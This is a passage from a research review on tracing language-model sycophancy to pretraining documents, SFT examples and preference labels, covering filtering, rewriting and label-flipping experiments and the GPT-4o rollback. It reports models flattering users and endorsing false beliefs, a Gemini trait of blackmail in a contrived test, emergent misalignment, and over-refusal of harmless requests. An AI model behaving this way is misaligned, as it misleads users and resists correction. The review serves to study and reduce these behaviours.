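Part of this gap may come from format. The directions came from multiple-choice prompts, and subtracting one overall average from every score does not remove any difference between chats and plain text. The samples were also small. If one document in 10,000 taught deference, a sample of 4,000 would contain none of these documents about two times in three. Yet at 1,000 tokens per document, Olmo 3's pretraining text would contain about 590,000 such documents, more than twice the number of its preference pairs.

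How early sycophancy appears in pretraining can suggest how common the relevant documents are. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of Olmo 2 in which a suggested answer began to affect the model's responses within a few billion tokens of pretraining. If the documents were in random order, the texts responsible must have been common, because the model would have seen very few rare ones by then. However, some base models may have no sycophancy to trace. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that early evidence of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

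### Wording and disposition

Suppose the top-ranked document for a sycophantic reply is a polite forum exchange in which one poster objects and the other writes "You're right, I apologise". If the score is accurate, giving the exchange slightly more weight in training would make the pretrained model more likely to produce the reply. But the model may have learned from the exchange only how people word a concession, which a truthful assistant also needs to know, without becoming more likely to concede when the user is wrong. Similarly, an advice column full of sentences like "Your feelings are completely valid" could teach the model how to word emotional validation without making it less likely to question a user's account.

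One way to tell these apart is to score the exchange's influence on "You're right" in two sets of conversations, one where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. Scores of 0.05 on both would suggest that the model learned the phrase, or agreement in general, from the exchange. Scores of 0.05 when the user is wrong and 0.01 when the user is right would be evidence that the exchange promotes misplaced agreement.

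A researcher can also edit the document and score it again, as Grosse and colleagues recommend. This takes little compute, because each edited version needs only one new gradient. The poster could concede to a correct objection in one version, concede to a mistaken objection in another, and thank the critic but stand by the original answer in a third. If the two concessions score about the same, the document probably supplies wording. If the concession to a mistaken objection scores much higher, misplaced deference itself seems to matter, provided that the model can recognise the mistake.

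Both tests concern only the pretrained model, and later training may erase or amplify the effect.

Vetter and colleagues tested whether documents that activate a persona can also produce its behaviour. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases. For three features, they also turned 1,000 selected documents into prompts and answers, keeping the human authors' content and tone. After fine-tuning on these, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned replies at most 4.6% of the time, and in that run 32% of its replies were incoherent. They then had a language model write new prompts and answers inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning on these new pairs raised the misalignment rate to 10.4%, with under 10% of replies incoherent. With model-written pairs inspired by random documents, the misalignment rate was 4.0%.

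The documents' content therefore contributed to the behaviour, but mainly after a language model had rewritten it as an assistant's answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the model-written phrasing. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona learned in pretraining to the assistant role, rather than teach a new one. By analogy, forum threads and advice columns could teach a model what a deferential person sounds like, and later training could teach it that the assistant is such a person. But fine-tuning a finished chat model on 1,000 documents is very different from pretraining on billions, so human-written text could have contributed more to the disposition than this experiment suggests.

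A more direct test would be to pretrain two models, one without the suspected documents, give both the same post-training, and compare their sycophancy. Even this could miss an effect if the models can learn the same behavior from other documents. *Under the Influence* describes an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed constructions such as "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus, and their models still learned the construction from related ones. A model trained without forum concessions might likewise learn deference from customer-service replies or polite dialogue in novels, so equal sycophancy in the two models would not prove that the forum threads had no influence on the original model.

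## Tracing sycophancy to supervised fine-tuning examples

SFT datasets are far smaller than pretraining corpora, so a researcher can score every example, remove the highest-ranked ones and retrain the model. SFT is also a plausible source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues compared checkpoints and found that most of the rise in social sycophancy came from SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and SFT together, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning.

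### Removing the highest-ranked examples

Rosser and Lee ran the most direct test in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026). They started from the Olmo 3 7B checkpoint saved after mid-training and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers. To make repeated training affordable, they trained only a LoRA adapter. They then chose seven behaviours that the fine-tuned model showed more often than the original checkpoint:

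- telling users that their feelings are valid
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- using bold type and other formatting
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

Only the first is a form of sycophancy, and only one part of social sycophancy. The study did not test flattery or sycophantic agreement. For each behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored replies to 100 questions against a rubric. On the validation rubric, a reply that prominently included "your feelings are valid" scored +5, and one that dealt only with the facts scored −5.

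Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples in four ways. One was EK-FAC. Another was a probe, a linear classifier that they trained to separate the activations of high-scoring and low-scoring replies written by Olmo 3 32B. An example's score was its projection onto the classifier's direction. The activation-shift method compared the model before and after SFT:

score of x = v · [h₁(x) − h₀(x)],

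where h₀ and h₁ are the average activations on example x before and after SFT, and v is the direction of the same change averaged over queries that bring out the behaviour. Finally, Gemini 3 Flash read each example and rated its likely influence from −5 to 5. Its prompt told it to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs, such as accepting flawed premises, deferring to the user's framing or avoiding disagreement. When it ranked examples for validation, this judge was therefore looking for something close to sycophancy in general.

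For each ranking, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples, retrained from the same checkpoint, and compared the result with that of removing a random 10%. They repeated the test at 25%. The four methods generally did no better than random removal. The main exception was refusal, for which the probe and the judge worked best.

Models retrained without the top 10% of examples told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. This is surprising because so few examples contain the phrase. Only about 50 of the 25,000 combine "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", and about 300 contain "feeling" at all, so the 2,500 removed examples could have included all of them.

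Removing the probe's top examples for ethical frameworks reduced that behaviour, but this was because training had failed to turn the model into an assistant. The retrained model resembled the mid-training checkpoint on every other behaviour too. A model that can't hold a conversation will also validate users' feelings less often, so a retraining test for sycophancy needs a separate check that the model still works as an assistant.

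Rosser and Lee also removed progressively more examples in the order the judge ranked them for presenting both sides. The behaviour declined, but no faster than with random removal.

These null results do not rule out modest effects. If each reply were scored only as validating or not, and about half were validating, the difference between two models tested on 100 questions could have a standard error of 7 percentage points. The small training run also produced a weak assistant. A judge rated 49% of its replies as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published SFT model.

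### A planted control

The methods did better when Rosser and Lee put the cause of the behavior into the training data themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary chat examples. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining. GPT-4o judged each resulting model's replies to eight questions, with 100 replies per question.

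| Removal method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shifts | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC outperformed random removal by only 1.8 points, about one standard error for samples of this size. It removed more of the financial examples than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment. The number of planted examples a method finds can therefore be a poor guide to how much removing them helps.

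The control shows that the judge and the probe can find a cause, so their failure on validation is informative. EK-FAC's failure is less informative because it hardly worked on the control either. The control was an easy test even for the judge, because half of the data came from one conspicuously bad source. Kowal and colleagues also reduced a trait by filtering similar datasets that were half misaligned.

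### A diffuse signal or an elicited persona

Rosser and Lee propose two explanations. SFT may teach the behaviours through small contributions from almost every example. Alternatively, the mid-training checkpoint may already contain one or more assistant personas that include these behaviours, and SFT may only elicit them. In that case, almost any set of assistant-like answers would bring out the whole persona, and removing particular answers would have little effect.

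Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the checkpoint on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Almost all the behaviours still appeared. For example, a model trained only on code leaned politically liberal. Bold formatting and validation were less prominent than after full SFT, and refusal did not increase. When they added the top 25% of examples for refusal to the coding data, refusal returned, which confirms that it depends on examples the methods can find.

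The coding result fits both explanations, since coding answers could also carry a faint trace of each behaviour. A better test is whether the checkpoint shows the behaviours before any SFT. This is hard to measure because only 14.5% of its replies were usable assistant answers. Rosser and Lee therefore tried starting its reasoning with "Okay," and, separately, counting only the usable replies. This closed the entire gap between the checkpoint and the fine-tuned model for some behaviours, but not for validation, refusal or bold formatting.

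In another test, Rosser and Lee took replies from the published SFT model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had both that model and the mid-training checkpoint continue them. The checkpoint usually showed the behaviour too, except when the behaviour was validation or refusal. They concluded that SFT had taught these two and mostly elicited the others, though they say this needs further investigation.

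SFT apparently taught the model to offer validation, and filtering did not remove this behaviour. A diffuse signal is a more plausible explanation than elicitation alone, because thousands of slightly accommodating answers could teach a model to reassure people even if few of those answers mention feelings. Both explanations could be partly true. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3's base model already offered emotional validation and did so much more often after SFT, which suggests that SFT strengthened an existing tendency.

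Removing an SFT example may leave something similar in the mid-training data, because Olmo 3's mid-training included Tülu 3 data that its developers reused for SFT. One reader of the study raised this point, and Rosser and Lee had already repeated some experiments from the checkpoint before mid-training. After four times as much training, that model behaved as a coherent assistant and showed mostly the same behaviours.

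Filtering worked somewhat better from this earlier checkpoint, especially for validation at 10%. The gap between training on a narrow subject and training on the full mix was also larger. Both differences are consistent with mid-training having supplied part of the behaviour. But the models that scored lower on a behaviour were often also worse assistants, so some of the improvement may not be real.

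### Objections and a partial failure to replicate

Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from training examples and retrained, but the share of replies containing bold type did not fall. Bold formatting should be the easiest behaviour to remove, because a program can find every instance of it. A reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude found that removing bold from the right examples did help, and said that Rosser and Lee had changed only the coding data.

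The reader also could not reproduce the original difference between the models. Rosser and Lee found bold type in 29% of replies before SFT and 96% after it, but the replication, which used a chat template for the prompts, found it in 69% before SFT. The reader warned that the two sets of questions may have differed. If the 69% figure is right, SFT added less bold type than Rosser and Lee believed, which supports elicitation. But the successful removal weakens their claim that editing the data does not work. The bold experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether editing could reduce sycophancy.

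Another reader objected that the title was too broad, and the reply acknowledged that the work has no bearing on filtering pretraining data. A third compared the result with "phantom transfer", in which a preference, such as one for Catholicism, passes from one model to another even after researchers remove every example that seems to express it. This reader suspected that features scattered through the text strengthen a persona that holds the preference. The reply instead suggested subtle differences of meaning that a reader with enough expertise could recognise. The disagreement matters in practice because a better judge could find subtle meanings but might never find scattered features that no reader can interpret.

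Whole examples may also be the wrong unit to remove. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) studied biases that a model acquires from another model's outputs, even when those outputs seem unrelated to the biases. Attribution-based filters worked inconsistently across models and biases, but removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole examples. For sycophancy, a developer could similarly exclude an opening such as "You're right" from the training loss and keep the rest of the answer, though no one appears to have tested this.

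### Replacing answers instead of removing them

If most of a dataset teaches the same habit, a model can still learn it after a small part of the data is deleted. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* demonstrates this with two Gemini traits, doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied which model had written the answers. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely disappeared with the original Olmo answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

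The researchers then changed the training data only for the 734 prompts where an answer from either source mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with the original Olmo answers removed the confusion about dates, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for blackmail, using 540 prompts that had led to role-play. Both sets of examples were small and recognisable, but deleting them did not help, apparently because the remaining answers contained related behaviour.

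Google DeepMind points out that attribution usually estimates the effect of removing a little data, so it works poorly when any large enough subset would cause the behaviour. Replacing an example also changes the training signal more than deleting it does. In the one-parameter model, correcting an agreeing response had more than twice the effect of deleting it.

Which model had written the answers made little difference to one trait, Gemini's tendency to express negative emotion when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. None of the three traits is sycophancy, so it remains unknown whether replacing the answers would reduce sycophancy.

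### Rewriting the examples that influence functions select

Luo and colleagues compared deletion and replacement, using influence functions to choose the examples. The behaviour they studied was abstention, measured as described earlier. They used EK-FAC to score 64,000 SFT examples from the Tülu 3 mixture for Olmo 2, then selected the 1,600 with the highest scores, which should increase abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should reduce it.

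They tried four changes on each group, and on random groups of the same size:

- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight in the training loss
- replacing their answers with one of 80 stock refusals
- replacing their answers with one of 20 stock statements of compliance

After each change, they retrained from the base model with the data in the same order. They did this for four models with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

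Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Neither changing the amount of extra weight nor selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600 produced a consistent pattern. Rewriting examples raised or lowered abstention as intended, and rewriting more of them generally had a larger effect. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after Luo and colleagues inserted refusals.

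| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest-ranked rewritten | Lowest-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The choice of examples mattered. In Olmo 2 7B, rewriting random examples raised abstention by 3.3 points, compared with 12.8 and 16.4 for the two selected groups. In three of the four models, rewriting the lowest-ranked examples raised abstention more than rewriting the highest-ranked ones. In one of the lowest-ranked examples, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original answer compares them anyway. Replacing such an answer with a refusal reverses what the example teaches, whereas many of the highest-ranked answers were already refusals.

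A concept direction was less useful for choosing examples to rewrite as refusals. Luo and colleagues selected the examples that projected most strongly onto a direction for unanswerable questions. Rewriting these examples to comply had a large effect, but rewriting them as refusals had little, probably because many of the answers were already refusals. Influence scores also outperformed TRAK, plain gradient comparisons and selection by loss in Olmo 2 1B. Rankings from that small model usually beat random selection when applied to the other three models, so a developer might not need to compute scores for every large model.

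As a side effect, rewriting lowered the share of Olmo 2 7B's abstentions that were justified. The share fell from 77.0% to 70.7% after rewriting the highest-ranked examples, to 67.7% after rewriting the lowest-ranked, and to 72.7% after rewriting random ones.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on Olmo 2 7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows safety scores out of 100 on two benchmarks of harmful requests, where higher means safer. With no change to the data, the model scored 79.2 on WildJailbreak and 84.1 on HarmBench.

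| Benchmark | Change | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Deletion | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| WildJailbreak | Double weight | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| WildJailbreak | Refusals inserted | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| WildJailbreak | Compliance inserted | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| HarmBench | Deletion | 82.5 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| HarmBench | Double weight | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 |
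| HarmBench | Refusals inserted | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| HarmBench | Compliance inserted | 41.6 | 58.4 | 63.1 |

Rewriting examples again had much larger effects than deleting them or giving them extra weight, but the ranking mattered more on HarmBench than on WildJailbreak. Inserting compliance into random examples was almost as damaging as inserting it into the highest-ranked ones on WildJailbreak, but far less damaging on HarmBench.

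Luo and colleagues also warn that inserting refusals made the model reject harmless requests, citing a drop from 51.6 to 25.2 on another benchmark, XSTest. However, inserting compliance into the same examples also lowered the score to 25.2, so unnecessary refusals may not fully explain the drop.

### Applying the rewriting result to sycophancy

The finding most likely to hold in other settings is that deleting training examples has little effect. Rosser and Lee found this for validation, and Blank and colleagues could not reduce sycophantic agreement by filtering out 60,000 preference pairs.

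There is also some evidence that different training answers can reduce sycophancy. Wei and colleagues (2024), cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, made models less likely to follow a user's opinion by fine-tuning them on synthetic data. But they did not use influence scores to choose which existing answers to rewrite, so their result does not show whether ranking answers by influence score would help.

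Luo and colleagues' study comes closest to sycophancy in its questions that rest on a false premise, since accepting a doubtful premise is one form of social sycophancy. Rewriting made models decline these questions more often, but declining a question does not correct the user. One stock refusal begins "I cannot independently verify the premises underlying your question", which would be a poor reply to someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia.

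Stock answers are a bigger problem for sycophancy than for abstention. The same refusal suits almost any unanswerable question, but the right response to "No, it's Sydney" depends on whether the user is correct. Replacing every agreeing answer with a disagreeing one would teach the model to contradict people. Rewriting a flattering answer requires judging the quality of the user's work. Luo and colleagues say their method best suits behaviours with a clear opposite, and leave other behaviours to future work.

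Even if rewriting the answers reduced sycophancy, that would also not prove where the sycophancy came from. The 1,600 new answers could counteract a habit that the model learned from different data. A ranking may therefore help a developer choose which examples to rewrite without identifying the source of the sycophancy.

A direct test would rank SFT examples by their influence on sycophantic agreement, then rewrite the selected answers so that they correct false claims and confirm true ones. The controls should be random examples in which users also make claims. If the controls were drawn from all SFT examples, the ranking could appear to succeed merely by finding conversations that contain a claim, which a simple classifier could do with much less compute.

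## Tracing a reward model's bias to its preference labels

An SFT answer gives the model a reply to imitate, but a preference label only records which of two replies a labeller liked better. The same two replies about Canberra and Sydney can train a reward model to favour correction or agreement, depending on the label. A wrong label is easy to fix once found, because reversing it doesn't require a new answer. Min and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find such labels.

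### The influence of a labelled pair

For a prompt x with chosen reply y⁺ and rejected reply y⁻, let m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) be the margin between the two rewards. The loss on the pair is −log σ(m), and its gradient is

∇L = −w ∇m, where w = 1 − σ(m) and ∇m = ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻).

The weight w is the probability that the reward model gives to the opposite of the label. If f is the same loss summed over a set of validation pairs j, the score of a training pair z becomes

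influence score of z = −Σⱼ wⱼ w_z ∇mⱼᵀ H⁻¹ ∇m_z.

If the chosen reply in every validation pair is the less sycophantic one, a training pair whose chosen reply is the more sycophantic one tends to have a positive score, because training on it narrows the validation margins. Anything that affects both rewards equally, such as the subject of the conversation, cancels out of ∇m.

Reversing a label changes m to −m, and the gradient of the new loss is σ(m) ∇m. The estimated effect of a replacement depends on the new gradient minus the old one, which here is σ(m) ∇m + (1 − σ(m)) ∇m = ∇m. A reversal therefore has a weight of 1, whereas a deletion has a weight of w. If the reward model gives the labelled preference a probability of 90%, reversing the label has ten times the estimated effect of deleting the pair. If the model has memorised a wrong label, w is small, so the label can rank low on the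 ordinary score.

### Finding labels flipped toward sycophancy

Min and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each reply for sycophancy from 1 to 5. Min and colleagues flipped the label when the chosen reply was rated less sycophantic than the rejected one by less than 1.5 points. They flipped 4.17% of the labels, or about 625. The 1.5-point limit excluded the pairs with the most obvious differences. The ratings were imprecise and combined flattery and agreement in one score. On a sample of 100 replies, they correlated at 0.56 with the ratings of two researchers, whose own ratings correlated at 0.62 with each other.

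They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on the altered data and scored every pair with compressed DataInf. The validation set was 171 separate pairs in which the chosen reply was less sycophantic. In a parallel experiment, they flipped 6.56% of labels to favor longer replies. The table gives the AUC for each method of detecting the flipped labels.

| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
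| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low probability of the label under the reward model | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Uncertainty of the reward model | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from validation activations | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to the nearest validation activations | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence scores clearly did best, even though Min and colleagues helped the two distance methods by choosing the layer with the highest AUC for each. Sycophancy was harder to detect than length for every method, probably because it depends on what the user said.

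Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three examples, then asked which reply in each pair was more helpful and honest. They treated a label as suspect if the model disagreed with it. At the same false-alarm rate, the detection rate using influence scores was 14.8% higher than GPT-4o's and 11.9% higher than Gemini's. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not help.

This comparison probably underestimates how well language models can detect flipped labels. The same two models' sycophancy ratings had determined which labels to flip, so asking them to rate sycophancy again might have worked much better than asking about helpfulness. Newer models may also do better, since a language-model judge found far more of the planted examples than EK-FAC did in Rosser and Lee's control.

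### The number of false alarms

An AUC of 0.711 means that a flipped label ranks above an unflipped one 71% of the time. But there are 23 unflipped labels for every flipped one, so even a moderate error rate produces many false alarms. Min and colleagues report the share of unflipped labels that each detector does not flag when it catches 80% of the flipped ones. For influence scores, that share was 66.4% for length and 48.9% for sycophancy. The table converts these rates into numbers of pairs.

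| At 80% detection | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels in the data | 984 | 625 |
| Flipped labels found | 787 | 500 |
| False alarms | 4,710 | 7,350 |
| Share of flagged labels that were flipped | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| Share expected by chance | 6.6% | 4.2% |

To find 500 of the labels flipped toward sycophancy, a reviewer would have to read about 7,850 pairs, more than half the dataset. A reviewer picking pairs at random would have to read about 12,000. A stricter threshold finds fewer flipped labels but wastes less of the reviewer's time. On average across all detection rates, 12.1% of flagged labels were flipped, about three times the share expected by chance.

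Some of the false alarms may be pairs whose original labels were already biased. Only one of the four highest-ranked pairs had a flipped label, but Min and colleagues considered all four sycophantic. In one, a user thanks the assistant for analysing a story. The chosen reply offers sympathy for the user's "unhappy experience", and the rejected reply is "You're welcome!" None of the four users had made a false claim, so these pairs show misplaced sympathy, apology or praise rather than sycophantic agreement.

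### Flipping suspect labels back

Min and colleagues next reversed the highest-ranked labels and retrained the reward model. The table shows how often each model scored the chosen reply higher, both in the 171 validation pairs and in 150 pairs where the chosen reply was more sycophantic.

| Training data | Less sycophantic reply chosen | More sycophantic reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| With flipped labels | 55.6% | 74.0% |
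| Top 313 labels reversed | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Top 625 labels reversed | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| Top 939 labels reversed | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Original labels | 62.6% | 74.0% |

Reversing 939 labels raised accuracy on the validation pairs well above its level with the original labels. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra reversals removed bias already in the dataset. Most of the 939 must have been original human labels, because an average precision of 0.121 would be impossible if most had been planted.

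The improvement may instead come from reusing the same data. The 171 pairs used to measure it had also been used to compute the scores, so the method had selected the labels most likely to improve accuracy on those pairs. The sample is also small. The rise from 55.6% to 62.0% amounts to 11 pairs, and each percentage has a standard error of almost 4 points. Reversing the labels also lowered accuracy by 6 points on pairs where the more sycophantic reply was the better one.

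The direction of labelling errors may matter more than their number, because random errors partly cancel out while errors that all favour sycophancy do not. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that halving the average margin between chosen and rejected replies required randomly swapping about 16% of the preference labels for one reward model and 33% for another.

### The validation set defines the bias

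Influence scores find labels that conflict with the preferences in the validation set, whatever those are. When Min and colleagues searched for length bias using validation pairs in which the longer reply was better, the AUC was 0.202, so the ranking was mostly backwards. A mixed validation set worked, but less well than one in which all the chosen replies were concise. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses 100 randomly chosen validation pairs, which targets labels that reduce accuracy in general rather than a particular bias.

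Small validation sets were enough, as performance levelled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. The source of the pairs mattered more. When Min and colleagues took validation pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.620, barely above the 0.616 from using the reward model's own probabilities. HelpSteer2's prompts come from varied conversations with ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic-HH consists mostly of simple questions and answers. Min and colleagues did not repeat this test for sycophancy, but a validation set of quiz questions about capitals might be similarly ineffective for finding biased labels in conversations about relationships.

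Another option is to weight the preference pairs differently. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning in Practice* for length and formatting bias in a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Like Kreer and colleagues, they used covariances over sampled parameters, here to estimate how each pair's weight affected the loss on easy and hard test pairs. In the hard pairs, the worse reply was longer or more heavily formatted. They then calculated weights expected to improve performance on hard pairs and reduce it on easy ones, and retrained the model with five seeds. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy ones. To target sycophancy, the hard pairs could be conversations with mistaken users and the easy pairs conversations with correct users.

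Developers can also correct a reward model without finding the labels responsible for its bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes fine-tuning reward models on new preference pairs to counter biases such as a preference for vague or wordy replies. This reduced the models' average disagreement with human preferences by 6.9 percentage points.

### Bias in the original labels

Min and colleagues also searched Anthropic-HH with its original labels. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study, judged which reply was more helpful and honest without seeing the labels. For sycophancy, they disagreed with 55 of the 100 highest-ranked labels, compared with 33 of 100 random ones. For length, they disagreed with 47 of the 100 highest-ranked labels and 13 of 100 random ones.

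The ranking therefore found questionable labels, but the annotators also disagreed with many labels on random pairs, which shows that many disagreements were unrelated to the search. Reversing all of the top 100 labels for sycophancy would have corrected 55 and made wrong 36 that the annotators considered right; the other nine were ties. Reversing the random 100 would have corrected 33 and made 59 wrong. Automatic reversal is useful only near the top of the ranking, and lower down someone has to read the pairs.

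The annotators judged quality, not sycophancy, so the survey can't show how many of the 55 labels rewarded sycophancy. In one published example, a user says they checked online and found that the assistant was right about which of two banks is older. The user was correct, but the label rewards flattery because the labeller preferred an effusive reply beginning "Wow, thanks for doing that research" to a plain acknowledgement.

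Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined this distinction in far more data. They used their automated judge to rate how strongly each reply validated the user's claims in 41,783 examples from three datasets:

- HH-RLHF, another name for Anthropic-HH
- Chatbot Arena, where users vote between replies to their own prompts
- Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries

The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more validating reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one. The last column gives the same difference for replies that failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

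| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 | +0.1 |

Much of the preference for validation is a preference for agreeing with people who are right. But Chatbot Arena users also strongly preferred validation of invalid moral claims. The gap for replies that wrongly challenged a valid claim was −4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, so users penalized unwarranted contradiction more than they rewarded unwarranted agreement.

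These gaps give a rough idea of how realistic the planted bias was. Each flipped label removes a pair from one side and adds it to the other, so flipping 4.17% of labels shifts the balance between the two kinds of reply by 8.3 points, more than three times the natural gap of 2.3 points in HH-RLHF. The two studies measured sycophancy differently, but a detector that performs poorly on the planted bias would probably do even worse on the natural one. The natural gaps are also uncertain, because agreement between judge models on which replies were inappropriate was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.39 to 0.52). Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, so they did not measure how much sycophancy such gaps produce.

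### How optimization enlarges a small bias

A small preference can still have a large effect. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing reply in 55% of the pairs in which one reply endorses a false belief and the other corrects it. To match them, the reward model must score agreeing replies higher by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. In the idealized analysis by Shapira and colleagues, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of agreement by

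(average of e^(βr) over agreeing replies) / (average of e^(βr) over correcting replies),

where β is again the strength of the optimization. If all replies of each kind have the same reward, this ratio is e^(0.20β). A model that started out agreeing 10% of the time would agree 12% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 10 and 86% at β = 20.

Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply can create this difference in reward. A label comparing two agreeing replies may affect the reward model in other ways, but it is not direct evidence of whether labellers prefer agreement.

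The share of comparisons that agreeing replies win is not enough to predict whether optimization will make agreement more common. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall, but its average reward is 0.09 lower than the correction's because the bad replies have very low rewards. Very weak optimization would therefore reduce agreement. At β = 1, however, the odds of agreement would rise by 35%, because optimization shifts probability from the bad agreeing replies to the better ones. A search for labels that raise the average reward of agreement could miss this increase.

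Shapira and colleagues tested the theory with three public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to be accurate. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had another model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average reward and decreased it on the rest. The rewards may partly reflect style, because the instructions could have made the agreeing replies more encouraging in tone.

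The theory also suggests a correction that doesn't require tracing labels. Developers can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the example with the 55% preference, a penalty of 0.20 would keep agreement at 10%. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such replies during training, and the penalty would not reduce the sycophancy the model already had.

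### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a reward problem of this kind in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

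OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI's explanation may well be right, but it did not report in either statement that it had traced the behaviour to particular ratings or retrained the model without the new reward.

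Influence scores for individual ratings might not have confirmed or ruled out the explanation, because summing them would miss changes that were harmful only in combination. Retraining with different combinations of the three changes would test it directly, and there are only eight combinations.

A reward can also favour sycophancy without any human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony were to reward replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from a judge that followed these instructions, and other copies with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the first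 group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations and the second in 36.9%. Searching for mislabelled pairs would not have found the cause, because it was in the judge's instructions.

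## Tracing sycophantic agreement to preference pairs

In nearly half of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 7B's DPO, the label only records which of two models wrote each reply, and nobody compared the two replies. These labels can't contain errors of judgment, so a researcher has to look for the cause of sycophancy in how the chosen replies differ from the rejected ones.

### Probe-based attribution

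Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, matched these differences to a change in the model's behaviour. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The method has three steps:

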